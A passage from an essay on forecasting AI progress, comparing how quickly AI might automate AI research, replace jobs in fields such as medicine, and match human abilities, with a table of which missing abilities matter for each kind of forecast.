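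Claude Opus 5.5 beat that baseline by a factor of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) at about a thirtieth of the cost. Since December 2025, the leading models' scores on this measure have doubled every three months, compared with every 14 months before. But Sherburn finds no such acceleration when measuring the final quality of the results instead of the computing power.

The results of the two tests are compatible. Models seem to be good at working through a problem that someone has chosen for them, where each experiment shows whether the last idea worked. They are much worse at predicting which problems experts will think worth choosing. In a further sign of weakness, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that AI agents wrote about their own open-ended research, according to *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). Kapoor and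 colleagues describe "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on work that is easy to check and on open-ended work.

So automating research probably doesn't require bedside manner, but it may require this kind of judgement. People could supply it for a while by choosing the problems and leaving the rest to AI. That would speed up research a great deal, as it apparently already has at Anthropic, but the pace would eventually depend on how quickly people can choose problems.

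The claim that faster research will then supply the missing social abilities also needs a closer look. Imagine a team that improves a therapy chatbot in rounds, each with one month of design and six months of following patients. Ten rounds take 70 months. If AI makes the design work ten times as fast, they take:

10 × (0.1 + 6) = 61 months

That saves only 13%, because patients don't recover any faster. The team could test many versions at once or use simulated patients, although simulated patients have so far been a poor guide to how real people behave. A model might also learn the skill without such trials. People already rate the replies of today's chatbots as compassionate, and nobody built those chatbots through years of therapy experiments. AI could therefore acquire a social ability long before anyone has shown that it works. Some forecasters would count the ability at that point,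 but a hospital would need the evidence first.

### Why jobs may change more slowly than abilities

A better model isn't enough for a hospital to let an AI system discharge patients. Someone also has to decide who is responsible if a patient dies after the system sends them home, and the hospital has to retrain its staff, satisfy its insurer and persuade its doctors to rely on the system.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan build their view of AI around such bottlenecks. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and AI to transform society, but they think the speed of that transformation will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. In medicine, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but new drugs still have to go through years of clinical trials. Kapoor and colleagues don't treat such delays as permanent and want researchers to ask how drug testing could become faster.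 They also mention resistance to self-driving cars, which they describe as safer than human drivers, as a case where good performance hasn't been enough.

Some of the caution is justified. A hospital, for example, can be right to wait for independent evidence that a tool works. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) describes a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in its developer's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of the cases and sent doctors many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what the doctor already suspected.

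Some people who expect much faster progress accept part of this argument. AI 2027 is a well-known scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025) describes what both camps expected unless strong AGI arrived first. Existing benchmarks would probably saturate by 2028, but AI would keep failing at some routine real-world tasks until at least 2029, and high scores wouldn't mean that it had automated the work. That agreement predates this year's evidence of acceleration, and the condition about strong AGI now matters more.

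Slow adoption is also much less of an obstacle inside an AI company. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some OpenAI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of AI a day. They don't need a regulator's permission to let an agent debug a training run, and a failed experiment seldom hurts anyone. AI could therefore take over much of AI research within a few years while most hospitals and schools change slowly. The two camps disagree about what would happen next. The delay elsewhere could be short if superintelligence can solve organisational problems as well as technical ones, but it could be much longer if superintelligence still needs the consent of patients, voters and courts.

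Metaculus users seem to expect something in between. Their median forecast is that 39.7% of the US population will have a job five years after AGI, which is about two-thirds of today's share of about 60%. Only 28 people made the forecast, and the middle half of the forecast runs from 17.7% to 55.6%.

### Which forecasts each omission affects

An ability can matter a great deal for one forecast and hardly at all for another:

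| What the measures sample thinly or leave out | Automating AI research | Replacing jobs | Matching a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comforting, persuading and coordinating people | Small effect | Large effect in care, teaching, sales and management | Delays the date |
| Getting information from a confused or frightened person | Almost none | Large effect in medicine and social work | Delays the date |
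| Judging which problems are worth solving | Possibly large | Large effect in senior jobs | Delays the date |
| Movement and touch | Small effect while research happens on computers | Large effect in manual work and nursing | Depends on whether the definition includes a body |
| Trust and responsibility | Small effect inside a company | Large effect almost everywhere | None, because they depend on other people's decisions |
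| Having feelings | None | Some effect where customers want a person | Decisive if the definition includes experience, otherwise none |

Someone forecasting research automation can reasonably ignore most of the omissions that Kapor, Winfield and Grohol complained about, except tacit judgement about which problems are worth solving. Claude Fable 5 was clearly worse at this than experienced researchers. For forecasts of job automation, each missing ability matters in proportion to how much a job depends on it, so a single date for "the automation of work" is less useful than separate dates for different occupations, such as accountants and hospice nurses.

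Forecasts of when a machine will match a person are the most sensitive to these omissions, because the last ability to be matched sets the date. They also depend most on how the question is worded. Grace and colleagues told respondents to set aside the advantages of being human, and a forecaster who counts those advantages may have no date to give. For example, if a dying patient partly wants the company of another human being, better AI will never provide it.
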